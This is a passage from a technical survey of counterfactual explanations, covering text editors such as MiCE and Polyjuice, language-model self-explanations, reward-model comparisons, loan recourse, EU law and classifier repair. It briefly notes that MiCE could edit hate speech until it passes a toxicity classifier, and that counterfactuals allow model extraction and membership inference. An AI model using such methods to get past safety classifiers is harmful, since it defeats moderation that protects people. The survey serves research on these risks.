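MiCE first trains an editor to restore hidden words in each training text, given the rest of the text and its label. The hidden words are those with the largest gradients. To make a counterfactual, MiCE gives the editor the target label instead, hides part of the text, has the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways, and runs the classifier on each result. It uses binary search to look for the smallest share of words, up to 55%, that it has to hide to flip the classifier's output. If no edit flips the output, MiCE continues from the three most promising edits, for up to three rounds.

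| Task | Flip rate | Size of edit, as a share of the original words |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 100% | 17.3% |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 91.5% | 33.1% |

Using the gradient to choose words changed 17.3% of a film review on average, compared with 25.7% when words were chosen at random. Changing a third of a text is hardly minimal, though, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of an edit might have been enough to change the prediction. The search is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per film review.

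One of MiCE's shortest edits changed only the rating at the end of a film review, from 7/10 to 4/10. The classifier then labelled the review negative, even though the text still praised the film's "outstanding acting abilities". Ross and colleagues examined 902 short edits and found that MiCE changed ratings far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict. The editor might have contributed to this pattern, because it had also learned from labelled reviews, but the single edit shows that changing the rating alone could change the classifier's output.

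MiCE's edits can change the meaning of a text, which is its main difference from a word-substitution attack. They don't have to change the meaning, however, so some may be adversarial examples. Ross and colleagues warn that someone could use MiCE to edit hate speech until it gets past a toxicity classifier.

Polyjuice (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) generates edits before running the classifier. It uses the language model GPT-2, trained on pairs of similar sentences. A user can request a type of edit, such as negation, or leave blanks where the change should go. The user then runs the classifier on the results and selects the informative ones. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) questions how well this explains a particular classifier, since the classifier is used only to filter the edits. Polyjuice can also miss edits that are rare in its training pairs, so the generator's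 biases affect the explanation, as they do with images.

Generating edits first has an advantage, though, because Polyjuice also finds edits that should flip the output but don't. In one example, a classifier labelled both "It is great for kids" and the edited "It is great for no one" as positive. MiCE would have discarded that edit and kept searching.

Wu and colleagues tested whether people could learn anything new about a duplicate-question classifier from edits generated by Polyjuice. Thirteen graduate students saw how much each word mattered according to a standard explanation method, and tried out edits of their own. They then predicted the classifier's output on Polyjuice edits that the researchers' procedure had selected as surprising. They were wrong 45% of the time, little better than guessing. For example, replacing "friend" with "woman" in a question about helping a friend with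 depression flipped the output, although the explanation had given "friend" little weight.

### When the model writes text

A large language model usually produces text instead of choosing from a few classes, and it may produce different text each time it receives the same prompt. An edit can therefore appear to change the output when it has had no effect. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, deal with this by generating many outputs and having a separate classifier score each one for a property such as toxicity. If *G<sub>j</sub>* is the *j*-th output, *c* the classifier's score and *S* the prompt, the explanation is a set of words *E* for which

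$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c\big(G_j(S \setminus E)\big) < \tau$$

Here *S* \ *E* is the prompt with the words in *E* replaced by underscores, and τ is a threshold that the original prompt exceeds. *E* must have no smaller part that is enough on its own. The method tries single words first, then combinations.

The prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" illustrates the idea. Over 100 runs of GPT-2, the stories were negative on average, and removing "horrible" made the average positive. Many individual stories were still negative, so a user who wanted almost no negative stories would have needed a different explanation, and there might not have been one.

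In another test, Goethals and colleagues looked for words in news headlines that led two small language models to write right-leaning articles. They generated ten articles per edit and accepted the edit if fewer than five leaned right. With so few articles, an edit that hid a word but left the true rate at 60% would still pass about one time in six, so a 12-word headline could yield two false explanations. Retesting each accepted edit on newly generated articles would remove most of these.

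### Explaining reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, because a single score means little on its own. Its counterfactuals are rewritten responses that reverse the reward model's preference.

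One study used GPT-4o to rewrite pairs of preferred and rejected responses along 15 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness. For each attribute, GPT-4o picked out the relevant words, then made the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. The reward model then scored the rewrites. Those that didn't reverse its preference are informative too, because they suggest that the attribute mattered less.

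The method found counterfactuals for both responses in 69% of comparisons on a data set about harmlessness, 80% on one about helpfulness and 33% on a third with much longer responses. Polyjuice and unguided rewriting by GPT-4o did so in at most 26%. As with Polyjuice, the reward model doesn't guide the rewriting, so the rewritten responses may not reverse the model's preference.

The explanations exposed some worrying preferences. One reward model correctly preferred a response that avoided helping a user bet on dog fights, but scored that response higher when GPT-4o made it disrespectful or added false information. Jiang and colleagues found that two larger reward models also favoured disrespectful rewrites.

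Large edits make it harder to know which attribute caused a change in score. The average edit distance was above 0.6 on the two data sets with short responses, which suggests that most of the words changed. A rewrite meant to reduce politeness could also have made the response longer or more direct.

### Asking the model to write its own counterfactual

A language model can also write a counterfactual for its own decision. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models to reverse the sentiment of a paragraph with as few edits as possible, then checked whether the same models classified the edited paragraph as having the opposite sentiment. This takes much less computation than a search, but a search such as MiCE tests every candidate before returning one. A self-written counterfactual is untested until someone gives it to the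 model in a separate conversation, where the earlier answer can't influence the new one.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how good these guesses are. They put simple tables into words, with two to four features per case, and asked seven language models to predict income, house prices or heart disease. They recorded each model's answer for every possible combination of features, up to 1,936 per task, so they knew exactly which change was the smallest that would flip it. They could then calculate how far a valid counterfactual *x′* went beyond the closest one, *x*\*:

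$$\text{excess distance} = d(x, x') - d(x, x^*)$$

A value of 1 is the distance from one extreme of the data to the other.

| Request | Average flip rate, income task | Exactly the smallest change, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Any counterfactual | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| The smallest counterfactual | 36.3% | 14.9% |

When the models were not asked for small changes, they usually flipped their answers by changing the input far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 flipped its answer every time, but its edits exceeded the smallest possible change by an average of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to describe a house worth more than $1.5 million, it gave every feature its largest allowed value in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change, o3 flipped its answer only about 40% of the time, although its successful edits were within 0.02 of the smallest possible.

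The models trained to reason step by step could compare distances almost perfectly, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures. Inconsistent answers don't explain them either, because when the researchers reworded the income question for one model in 50 ways, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. In 30 samples of another model's written reasoning, the researchers found no attempt to predict its own answers. Telling the model to predict them raised its flip rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

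Larger models do better on ordinary text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, and the edits generally stayed close to the original text. Film reviews may be easier than tables because replacing a few emotional words is often enough. Nobody knows the smallest possible edit to a review, so these results don't show that the models found it.

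Kalyvas and colleagues call the flip rate "faithfulness", but it measures only validity. They also compared the edits with passages that people had marked as evidence, and found that larger models edited these passages more often. Agreement with the marked passages can be misleading, though, because when the researchers asked models to name the important words before editing them, the edits were smaller and matched the passages better but flipped the answer less often.

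Training may reduce the conflict between flipping the answer and keeping the edit small. *Macro* (2026) trains models to prefer counterfactuals that do both, and reports that validity rose by 12.55% while edits became slightly smaller. Developers would need to check whether this training also changed the decisions they wanted to explain.

For now, a sensible compromise is to ask the model for several counterfactuals, test each in a fresh conversation and keep the closest one that works. The model proposes the edits, as MiCE's editor does, and the tests show whether they work.

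### Predicting answers to altered questions

An explanation might help someone predict a model's answers even if it doesn't describe the model's reasoning accurately. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tested this with 28 participants. The study concerns explanations in general, not counterfactual explanations. Its counterfactuals were the altered questions used to test the participants.

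Participants saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation, which was either its step-by-step reasoning or a justification written afterwards. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, since the explanations always came second.

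Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the altered question. When the altered question reversed an assumption in the original, prediction accuracy was 36% without the explanation and 40% with it, both worse than guessing. Some explanations misled participants. For example, one compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a clue to GPT-4's answer about police officers and abandoned a correct prediction.

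Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report more encouraging results, but with language models making the predictions. They tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them drawn from real data. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

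If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the result is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%. The actual results ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on this measure than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

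These gains may not carry over to people. Hong and Roth also used language models as predictors, and explanations raised the models' accuracy by an average of 15 to 31 percentage points, compared with 2 for the human participants. Part of that gap may be because the models could decline to predict, while the participants always had to guess. But on the questions both answered, the models' predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, so the models are a poor substitute for testing explanations on people.

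## Advice that must hold outside the model

Someone who uses a valid counterfactual as advice has to make the change in real life and apply again, perhaps a year later. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) pointed out that such advice assumes, among other things, that each feature change corresponds to a clear action and that the model stays the same in the meantime.

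Take the applicant from the income-and-savings example, whose score is 10 points short of approval. Suppose they earn £30,000 and have £2,000 in savings. With both amounts in thousands of pounds, the lender's score is

$$f = 3\times\text{income} + 4\times\text{savings} - 108$$

The closest counterfactual under L2 distance adds £1,200 of income and £1,600 of savings. Under L1 distance, it adds £2,500 of savings and leaves income unchanged. Both counterfactuals are valid, but either may not help this applicant in practice.

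### Changes with side effects

Suppose the score also included 2 points for each year in the current job, and an applicant with four years in their job was still 10 points short. A search that treats the features as independent would find that about £3,330 more income closes the gap. The applicant gets that raise by changing employers, which earns 10 points for income but loses 8 for length of employment, so the lender refuses them again. They would have needed a raise of £6,000 to be approved after changing employers.

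Advice that ignores side effects can also be too demanding. *Algorithmic Recourse: from Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2021) gives the example of a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. If the balance stays fixed, their salary has to rise to $100,000. But if people save 30% of any extra salary, a rise to $85,000 is enough for approval because it also adds $3,000 to the balance.

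Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of altered inputs:

$$\min_a\; \text{cost}(a) \quad\text{such that}\quad f(x_a)\ge 0$$

Here *x<sub>a</sub>* is the applicant's data after action *a* and all its effects. Calculating it requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each feature depends on the others and on personal circumstances that the lender doesn't record. The calculation has three steps:

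1. Work out from the applicant's data what their unrecorded circumstances must be, such as how much less they save than others with the same salary.
2. Set the features that the action changes to their new values.
3. Recompute every feature that depends on them, keeping the unrecorded circumstances fixed.

A lender rarely knows these equations. In *Algorithmic Recourse under Imperfect Causal Knowledge* (2020), Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee successful recourse without the true equations, and proposed choosing actions that work with high probability instead. An ordinary counterfactual search has the same problem, because it in effect assumes that no feature affects any other.

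The search also needs an estimate of how hard each action would be for the applicant. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether distance is a good substitute for such an estimate. Twenty crowd-workers each compared 20 pairs of recommendations for made-up loan applications. They preferred the closer recommendation, measured by L1 distance with each change divided by the feature's range, in 63.81% of cases. A second measure weighted each feature by how hard the researchers thought it was to change, and the workers preferred the recommendation that scored better on it in only 36.29% of cases.

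These two percentages describe the same choices, because the team used only pairs on which the two measures disagreed. The first figure therefore shows only how closeness performed against one poor alternative, and it could be quite different for ordinary pairs. The workers' comments are more informative. One worker would rather move from the private sector to a government job than ask for a smaller loan, the opposite of what the researchers' weights implied.

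Choudhury and colleagues then studied 41 people over two days and built a model of how they choose. It first discards any recommendation that changes some feature by more than the person will accept. From the rest, it picks the one with the smallest

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

where the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* come from that person's earlier choices between pairs. The model predicted which recommendation people preferred with 84.37% accuracy. Nobody in the study had to carry out the advice, so it doesn't show whether people would manage to.

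### Higher scores without better repayment

Our applicant could follow the L1 advice by borrowing £2,500 from a relative and temporarily putting it in a savings account. The classifier would then approve the loan, but the applicant would be no more likely to repay it and would have a second debt.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse*, distinguish acceptance, which means that the model's decision changes, from improvement, which means that the real outcome changes. Their method replaces the condition on the score with one on the outcome:

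$$\min_a\; \text{cost}(a)\quad\text{such that}\quad P\big(Y=1 \mid do(a),\,x\big)\ge\gamma$$

*Y* = 1 means the applicant repays, and *do*(*a*) means they carry out the action rather than just resemble people with those features. With γ at 0.9, the method recommends an action only if it gives the applicant at least a 90% chance of repaying. The borrowed deposit fails this test because savings that appear overnight don't cause repayment. Paying off an expensive debt might pass.

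The condition no longer includes the classifier's score, so the applicant could improve and still be refused. König and colleagues deal with this by designing the decision system to predict accurately both before and after people act on the advice. The probability of improvement then also gives a guarantee about acceptance. One version of the method needs the full causal equations. A weaker version needs only a diagram of which features affect which, but its guarantee applies to a group of similar applicants, not to the individual.

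Demanding improvement is harsh on an applicant who would have repaid the loan but was refused by mistake. They have nothing to improve, and the smallest change that satisfies the classifier would lead to the correct decision. Contesting the refusal would be better still, and a counterfactual that changes an irrelevant feature can help them do so. For example, learning that two more pets would have secured the loan gives the applicant good grounds for a complaint, even though getting more pets would be bad advice. A lender should therefore keep the explanation of the refusal separate from the advice about what to do next.

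### Why the closest counterfactual is the first to fail

An attack that minimises distance stops at the decision boundary or just past it, because every further step adds distance. An applicant who follows the resulting advice has almost no points to spare. If they earn £50 less than planned and save exactly what the advice said, their score is −0.15 and the lender refuses them again.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, showed that recourse at minimal cost isn't robust to small uncertainty in the applicant's data. Their alternative requires the same action to work for everyone whose data are nearly the same:

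$$\min_a\; \text{cost}(a)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(\tilde{x}_a)\ge 0\;\;\text{for all } \tilde{x} \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x$$

For a linear score with no causal effects between features, this amounts to aiming for a margin. An error of L2 size ε can lower the score by at most ε‖*w*‖, so the altered applicant has to score at least that much. As the earlier solution for a linear score implies, if *m* is the original gap and κ the margin, the closest suitable change has length

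$$\frac{m+\kappa}{\|w\|}$$

The margin therefore adds κ/‖*w*‖ to the change. With weights of 3 and 4, ‖*w*‖ is 5, so each point of margin adds £200 to the change the applicant must make.

Suppose the applicant's final income and savings each differ from the advised figures by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of £400. The score then has a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Margin | Extra income | Extra savings | L2 length of the change | Chance of another refusal |
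|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | £1,200 | £1,600 | £2,000 | 50% |
| 2 points | £1,440 | £1,920 | £2,400 | 16% |
| 4 points | £1,680 | £2,240 | £2,800 | 2% |

An applicant who follows the closest counterfactual still has about a 50% chance of refusal. Making the change 40% larger almost removes the risk. DeepFool makes the change only 2% larger, which adds 0.2 points here and lowers the chance of refusal to 46%. The optional margin in the Carlini–Wagner attack is more useful. Attackers raise it so that an adversarial example made for one model also fools others, and a lender could raise it so that advice survives small changes to the model.

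In these calculations, the extra effort that the margin requires always falls on the applicant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also looked at what the lender can do, and found that stable recourse becomes easier if the developer trains the classifier to behave almost linearly near each applicant and to rely more on features that people can change. Counterfactual training, which reduces a classifier's dependence on features such as age, has a similar purpose.

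### When the lender retrains the model

Lenders update their models as new data arrive. Suppose retraining lowers the weight on income from 3 to 2.9 and changes nothing else. An applicant who followed the lender's L2 advice exactly now earns £31,200 and has £3,600 in savings. Their score falls from 0 to −3.12.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, prepare for this by attacking the model's weights during the search:

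$$\min_{x'}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; L\big(f_{\theta+\delta}(x'),\,1\big) + \lambda\, d(x,x')$$

Δ is the set of weight changes that retraining might plausibly cause, and 1 means approval. The method, called ROAR, repeatedly finds the weight change that most harms the current counterfactual, then adjusts the counterfactual to withstand it. This is adversarial training with the roles of the input and the weights swapped, since ROAR attacks the weights and adjusts the input.

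The linear case again shows how much larger the change must be. If the weights can move by an L2 distance of at most ρ and the constant stays fixed, the score of *x′* can fall by at most ρ‖*x′*‖. With ρ at 0.1, our applicant needs a margin of about 3.2 points, which increases the length of the change by 32%, from £2,000 to about £2,640. This protects them against any retraining within that limit. But the margin is too small if the economy changes and the lender tightens its standards by 5 points, so the protection depends on choosing Δ well.

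The advice can itself cause the model to change. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), König, Fokkema and colleagues studied what happens when many applicants follow their recommendations and the lender then refits its model to the new data. Suppose hundreds of people put borrowed money into savings accounts. Savings then predict repayment less well, and retraining lowers their weight from 4 to 3. Someone who reached the old boundary by raising their savings to £4,500 now scores −4.5. They found that recommendations can become invalid in this way if they change features that don't cause the outcome, or if such features influence what the method recommends. They therefore advise against standard counterfactuals and ordinary causal recourse, and favour actions that change only causes of the outcome.

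Under this result, advice that makes applicants more likely to repay is also more likely to keep working, because it gives the lender less reason to change the rule. A margin protects against accidental changes, but it can't protect advice that stops working because too many people followed it.

A simpler option than any of these methods would be for the lender to guarantee approval to anyone who meets the stated conditions within, say, twelve months, even if its new model would reject them. The lender would then bear the risk that retraining changes the decision. It would also have a strong reason to avoid recommending borrowed deposits.

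### Whether the lender is helping people trick its model

Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether decision makers who issue counterfactuals are "tricking their own models", and how a decision maker could tell an attack from an explanation.

Freiesleben's definition requires a wrong output, so by that definition the lender is helping people trick its model when it recommends more pets, but not when it recommends a change that makes repayment likely. The search algorithm doesn't determine whether the advice is good, because DeepFool could return good advice for a classifier that uses only causes of repayment, and a careful recourse method could return bad advice for one that counts pets. Leemann and colleagues found that the choice of classifier often mattered more than the choice of search, which is consistent with this view.

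A lender's consent to giving out the advice doesn't make the loan affordable, even if one could argue that nobody is tricked because the lender knowingly publishes a change that an attacker would conceal. If the applicant defaults, the lender loses money and the applicant is left with a debt and a damaged credit record.

The harder problem is that nobody knows in advance whether an applicant who makes the advised changes would repay. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) showed that recourse can increase a classifier's errors across the population even when nobody is gaming it, because it moves people from regions where the classifier's predictions are fairly certain to regions near the boundary, where they are not. A lender can check for both problems afterwards by comparing the repayment rate of people who were approved after following its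 advice with that of other borrowers who had the same score. A clearly lower rate among those who followed the advice would mean that it had raised their scores without raising repayment to match.

### What the advice reveals about the model

Lenders worry that explanations will disclose how their models work, and with a linear score a single one can disclose everything. Our applicant knows their own data, (30, 2), and the lender tells them that (31.2, 3.6) would have been approved. If they know that this is the closest point on the boundary under L2 distance, they can work out the rest:

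1. The change is (1.2, 1.6). The shortest route to a flat boundary runs in the direction of the weights, so the weights are in the ratio 3 to 4.
2. The altered applicant lies on the boundary, and 3 × 31.2 + 4 × 3.6 is 108.
3. The lender therefore approves anyone for whom three times income plus four times savings exceeds 108.

L1 advice discloses less. It tells the applicant that savings of £4,500 would be enough at their present income, which is one point on the boundary. If a second applicant earning £20,000 learns that they need savings of £12,000, the two can draw a line through their points and recover the same rule. With more features, applicants would need to combine about as many points as there are features. Adding a margin to the advice hides little, because it shifts the recovered boundary without changing its direction.

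Each counterfactual for a neural network reveals only a small part of the model's curved decision boundary, but people can collect many counterfactuals. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model Extraction from Counterfactual Explanations*, showed that an adversary can use them to train an accurate copy of a model with relatively few queries. Counterfactuals can also reveal whether a person's record was in the training data. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, inferred this from the distance between the person and their counterfactual.

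A competitor could use a copied model, as could a fraudster looking for the easiest false statement to put on a form or a journalist checking whether the lender treats two groups differently. Limiting how many explanations each person can request would slow all three, but it conflicts with the advice to show people several counterfactuals so that they can choose one they can manage.

### What European law requires

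Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person gives explicit consent. When a lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant has at least the right to have a human intervene, to state their view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

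Neither article uses the word "explanation". The word appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble. Recitals are not legally binding, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes in summarizing the long dispute over whether a right to an explanation exists. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely ended that dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), when it held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated procedure worked and of its result.

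The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency gave her information that suggested her credit was very good, and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

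The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. It ruled that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. On counterfactuals, the Court said that the national court *could* find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is equally cautious, saying that this "could in particular be appropriate".

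The judgment therefore permits counterfactual explanations without requiring them. Two of its conditions matter for how a lender makes them:

- The words "actually applied" point towards faithfulness. A counterfactual from a retrained or substitute model could be clear and still describe a procedure that the lender never used.
- The person must be able to tell which data counted. The L1 advice mentions only savings, so a lender that sent nothing else would leave the applicant unaware that it had also used their income.

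According to the judgment, the explanation is meant to enable people to state their view and contest the decision. The judgment does not require a lender to give advice for the next application, recommend changes that improve repayment, or keep its model stable, all of which are researchers' proposals.

A lender cannot refuse an explanation simply by calling its model a trade secret. It must give the information it considers protected to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

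The EU's AI Act adds a second right. *Article 86*, in the current text published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that a deployer (here the lender) bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope points out, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 86 does not mention counterfactuals and, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, does not require the decision to be fully automated.

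Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 but did not change Article 86 or its date. Article 86's practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain because the postponed rules include the one that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the high-risk rules apply, unless the design later changes significantly. A lender could argue from either provision that it does not yet owe an explanation under Article 86, and the new regulation does not settle the question.

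Credit applicants may have little use for Article 86 in any case, because its third paragraph limits it to cases where other EU law does not already provide the right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring. It points instead to the Consumer Credit Directive, which applies as soon as the assessment of a borrower involves automated processing, but finds the content of the right under that directive "anything but clear". The words "only to the extent" in Article 86 also allow a narrower reading of this limit, in which the article still fills any gaps in the other laws.

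The consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, a requirement the current text does not spell out. The GDPR's rules may also change, since a second regulation that would amend them was still before the European Parliament in August 2026 (Kowalski, *AI Act*, 2026).

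## What developers and users gain

The benefit to developers is fairly easy to test. A developer who uses counterfactuals to find a shortcut the classifier relies on can retrain the classifier and measure its accuracy again. To test the benefit to people who receive explanations, researchers have to give them a task, such as predicting the model's next output, and see whether the explanations help.

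### Repairing a classifier with its own counterfactuals

Toxicologists count follicles in rats' ovaries to learn whether a chemical harms reproduction. They have to tell primordial follicles from growing ones, which have more layers of granulosa cells around the egg. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, examined a model that accurately told the two apart. Heatmaps of the pixels behind its decisions gave no sign that it used the cell layers, but they didn't show what it used instead. Counterfactuals suggested that it used size, because enlarging primordial follicles was enough to get them classified as growing. These counterfactuals explain a second classifier, which the team trained on cropped follicle images, so they are only indirect evidence about the original model.

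The team then used the counterfactuals to correct the classifier. Their procedure, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), has four steps:

1. Search for a counterfactual for each training image, with another class as the target.
2. Show both images to a teacher, who judges whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
3. If it has not, add the counterfactual to the training data with the original label.
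4. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

An enlarged primordial follicle, for example, goes back into the training data labelled "primordial", which trains the classifier not to treat size as decisive. The 2023 version also adds counterfactuals that the teacher accepts, with their new label. The search continues until the classifier is 80% confident in the target class, because training on images right on the decision boundary would hardly change the classifier.

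After three rounds of 100 counterfactuals each, the search removed granulosa cells instead of shrinking the follicle. The team had no follicle images free of the shortcut, so they judged this repair only by eye.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 1,507 follicles. The 776 small primordial and 459 large growing follicles fit the shortcut, while the 155 large primordial and 117 small growing ones don't. A rule based on size alone would be right 82% of the time, so the team used average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. The size rule scores 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two, so its average group accuracy is 50%.

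| Task | Shortcut | Before repair | After CFKD | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square (synthetic) | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Smiling faces | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Cancer in tissue slides | Differences between hospitals | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Follicles | Size | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

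These large improvements come from the teacher's judgements rather than from the extra images. On the synthetic squares, a teacher who accepted and rejected counterfactuals at random reduced the classifier to chance performance. Adding ordinary variations of the training images, made with a diffusion model, left the follicle classifier at 65.9%.

In most experiments, however, the teacher was another model, an "oracle" trained on data without the shortcut. The 2023 paper concedes that a developer with such data should train the classifier on it instead. Human teachers also improved the classifier in the small tests that included them, but there is much less evidence for repair by people than the table suggests.

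### Whether a simpler check would have found the shortcut

In the follicle example, anyone who already suspected size could have exposed the problem without an image generator by sorting the test images by size and computing accuracy in each group. The counterfactuals were useful because they suggested size in the first place, which the heatmaps had not.

Simpler repairs are also possible when the shortcut is already known. Bender and colleagues gave the other repair methods perfect labels showing which images contained the shortcut, but gave CFKD none. One of these methods, GroupDRO, which trains the classifier to do well on its weakest group, raised accuracy on the follicles to 79.2%, about three quarters of CFKD's improvement. A laboratory that already knows about the size problem might reasonably choose GroupDRO.

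CFKD has a clearer advantage when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. If every growing follicle were large, there would be no small growing follicles to give extra weight to. Counterfactuals can supply the missing combinations, and CFKD worked on the squares and smiling faces even when the shortcut matched the label perfectly.

When the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images, validation accuracy is a poor guide to progress. The 2023 paper instead uses *feedback accuracy*, the share of counterfactuals made from validation images that the teacher accepts. In its tests, feedback accuracy rose and fell with accuracy on data without the shortcut, while validation accuracy did not. But computing it takes more of the teacher's time, and the teacher can only reject a shortcut that is visible in the counterfactuals.

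### How much depends on the search

In the 2025 study, Bender and colleagues repeated the repair with four ways of generating the counterfactuals. Two of these are ACE, the attack through a diffusion filter described earlier, and SCE, which refines ACE by smoothing the classifier's gradients and looking for several different counterfactuals.

| Task | No repair | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
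| Squares | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Tissue slides | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

ACE matched SCE when the shortcut was a tag in the corner of the picture, but achieved nothing when it was the brightness of the whole background or the look of a hospital's slides. One cause the team names is a bias towards features that cover few pixels, which distance penalties and masks can produce. A developer who used only ACE could have concluded that the classifier had no shortcut to repair.

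Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, tested DiDAE, the method that changes one component of an image's code at a time without using gradients. It is therefore a rival to attack-based methods. They measured repair by the share of the remaining errors that it removed:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{100 - \text{accuracy before}} \times 100$$

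Accuracy is again the average over groups. The second column below counts a flip only if a separately trained copy of the classifier also changes its output, which excludes most adversarial noise.

| Method | Confirmed flips, hair colour | Gain, hair colour | Gain, squares | Counterfactuals per second, hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 20.0% | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.01 |
| ACE | 26.5% | 19.9% | 0.0% | 0.01 |
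| FastDiME | 12.0% | −5.6% | 8.8% | 1.25 |
| SCE | 92.0% | 23.4% | 88.8% | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 42.0% | 20.4% | 82.6% | 12.04 |

On real faces, DiDAE repaired the classifier about as well as ACE and slightly less well than SCE. It was much faster than ACE, making about 1,200 counterfactuals in the time ACE took to make one. None of the methods removed even a quarter of the errors on hair colour, so a developer should not expect results like those on the synthetic squares.

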